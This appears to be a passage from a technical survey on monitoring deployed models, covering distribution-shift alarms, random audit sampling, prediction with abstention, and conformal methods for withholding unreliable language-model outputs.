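*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses martingale methods to raise an alarm when a model's performance gets worse. The method limits the chance of a false alarm without restricting how the traffic changes, and it is designed to ignore harmless changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the average risk over all steps so far and compares it with the risk under normal conditions.

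Such an average can react slowly. Suppose a description predicts a million responses correctly, and then the mismatch rate jumps to 5%. The overall average passes 0.1% only after about 20,000 more requests, including about 1,000 mismatches. An operator who starts a new average every day would notice the change sooner, but would have fewer responses to judge from.

### Random checks on traffic that is not random

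Someone has to check the responses that a monitor counts, which is a lot of work if there are millions. The auditor can instead record all the traffic and check a random sample of it. The requests may depend on each other in any way, because the randomness comes from how the auditor chooses the sample. If a service records a million responses in a day, and 300 randomly chosen ones all match the description, with 95% confidence at most 1% of that day's responses contradict it. This is true even if all the users were working together, provided nobody could predict which responses the auditor would check.

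*CELEUS* (2026) uses this idea to evaluate language models. It treats the pool of test items as fixed, so only the evaluator's choice among them is random. The resulting bounds on the pool average form a confidence sequence, so the evaluator can stop at any time.

In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) draws a new random sample of power lines for each period. Grid operators need to know whether losing any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every line takes too long, so they use quick estimates to decide which ones to skip. In Manoharan's method, they also run the full calculation for the random sample, and skip other lines only when their estimates fall below a threshold that the sample supports.

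Thresholds set from past data failed on two of the three test grids when conditions changed. Of the skipped cases, 50% to 86% were overloads, against a permitted 15%. When the thresholds were set from a new sample each time, the rate stayed within the limit on all three grids, and the operator still avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. If the quick estimates are useless, the operator has to calculate every case, so the method remains safe but saves no calculations.

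An auditor of a language model would likewise need a new sample each day to certify that day's traffic. Like any random sample, each one would probably miss rare exceptions.

### Declining to predict

A reader can avoid mistakes by not predicting when unsure. In the simplest version, the reader predicts the small model's response only to requests the auditor has tested. Since the model always gives the same response to the same request, these predictions are never wrong, whatever users send. If the auditor has tested the 1,000 requests that make up 90% of the traffic, the reader abstains on the other 10%. If users switch to new requests, the reader abstains on all of them.

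A predictor can also use a list of candidate descriptions to predict responses to new requests. It makes a prediction only if all remaining candidates agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", observes the response and discards the candidates that were wrong. If the correct description is on the list, the predictor never makes a wrong prediction. *Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, proposed this standard for learners whose own actions affect what they see next.

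The drawback is that each "I don't know" may eliminate only one candidate. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) therefore allow a fixed number of mistakes and minimise abstentions. The table shows what is possible with any list of 1,048,576 candidates and two possible responses.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
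| 1 | about 2,000 |
| 20 | 0 |

With one mistake allowed, the predictor abstains whenever at least 1,024 candidates support each response, and otherwise follows the majority. Each such abstention removes at least 1,024 candidates, so the predictor abstains this way fewer than 1,024 times. If a majority answer is wrong, fewer than 1,024 candidates remain, and from then on the predictor answers only when they all agree. The last row is the halving algorithm.

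How often the predictor abstains also depends on how the requests are chosen. In an example from *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a predictor that answers only when all candidates agree abstains at most 2 log T times on average over T random requests. An opponent who always picks requests on which the candidates disagree can make the number of abstentions grow in proportion to T.

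*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies traffic that mixes random requests with requests chosen by an opponent. If abstentions count as errors only on the random requests, a predictor can keep its number of errors low even under attack. However, a single candidate must fit all the responses, and in the basic version the predictor also learns the true response to every request, even when it abstains.

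### Abstaining on an unfamiliar distribution

The predictor may have to learn from one distribution and then work on another without any feedback. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) argues that learning is possible for arbitrary new requests only if the predictor can abstain and can also see the new requests, though not the correct responses, beforehand. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) states the resulting guarantee for two possible responses. Apart from logarithmic factors, the predictor is wrong on a share of new requests of the order of

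√(d/n)

and abstains on at most a share ε of familiar ones. Here n is the number of training examples and d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns of responses the candidates can produce. For a list of 1,048,576 candidates, d is at most 20, so 10,000 examples give an error of about 4.5%, ignoring constants.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that without a limit on abstaining on familiar requests, a predictor that always abstained would satisfy the guarantee. No such limit applies to new requests, so if half of the deployment traffic is unlike anything in the training data, the predictor may abstain on about half of it.

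### Withholding a language model's outputs

An operator can also apply abstention to the language model itself, by withholding responses that seem unreliable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many responses the operator must withhold. Suppose the model's average error is μ, and the operator wants an average error of at most α among the released responses. Even if every withheld response is completely wrong, the operator has to withhold at least a share

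(μ − α) / (1 − α)

For example, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24% when picking out names in text. Reducing this to 10% requires withholding at least 15.6% of its responses. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an error of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%. Operators will usually have to withhold more, because they can't tell exactly which responses are wrong.

Operators often decide which responses to release by setting a threshold on a confidence score, using examples with known answers. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 tests, and the error among released responses exceeded the target in 14. A method that kept adjusting the threshold did no better at any of seven settings.

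A monitor that released responses only while the evidence supported the target never exceeded the target in the same 16 tests. Withholding every response would also have achieved this, but the monitor released 65% to 97% of responses on other data where the target was within reach. It needs feedback on whether responses were correct, including the ones it withheld. Kotte proves that a method that gets this feedback only for released responses, and sometimes releases one, cannot guarantee the target under arbitrary changes. Roughly, the reason is that such a method has no evidence when it releases its first response.

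In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) get this feedback from an automatic checker. Their main example is a hospital whose language model answers clinical questions and receives weekly updates. A contract requires that at most 5% of released answers fail the check, for instance because of a wrong dosage. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, the method tracks an imaginary gambler's stake, like the one used earlier for new kinds of failure. The stake grows when answers that meet the threshold pass the check, and shrinks when they fail. The system applies the most permissive threshold whose stake has grown large enough, and releases nothing until at least one stake has.

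With high probability, the share of flagged answers then stays below 5% plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of released answers. The guarantee assumes that less confident answers are at least as likely to fail as more confident ones, and that the risk at each threshold changes only slowly between restarts of the test. Of the ten methods compared in experiments, only this one always met its guarantee and still released answers. The experiments used medical, legal, financial and scientific questions, and included deliberate changes in the traffic and models that kept training.

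The method can take a long time to release its first answer. With a limit of 5% and δ = 0.05, a stake has to reach about 490, because the method tests 15 thresholds at once. This takes about 2,240 answers under Khosravi and Huo's betting formula, even if every answer passes the check. An operator who gets the checker's verdict before release could withhold each answer that fails, so the method is useful mainly when the verdict comes after release. The guarantee also covers only errors the checker can detect. If the checker tests only dosages, an answer that recommends the right dose of the wrong drug counts as correct.
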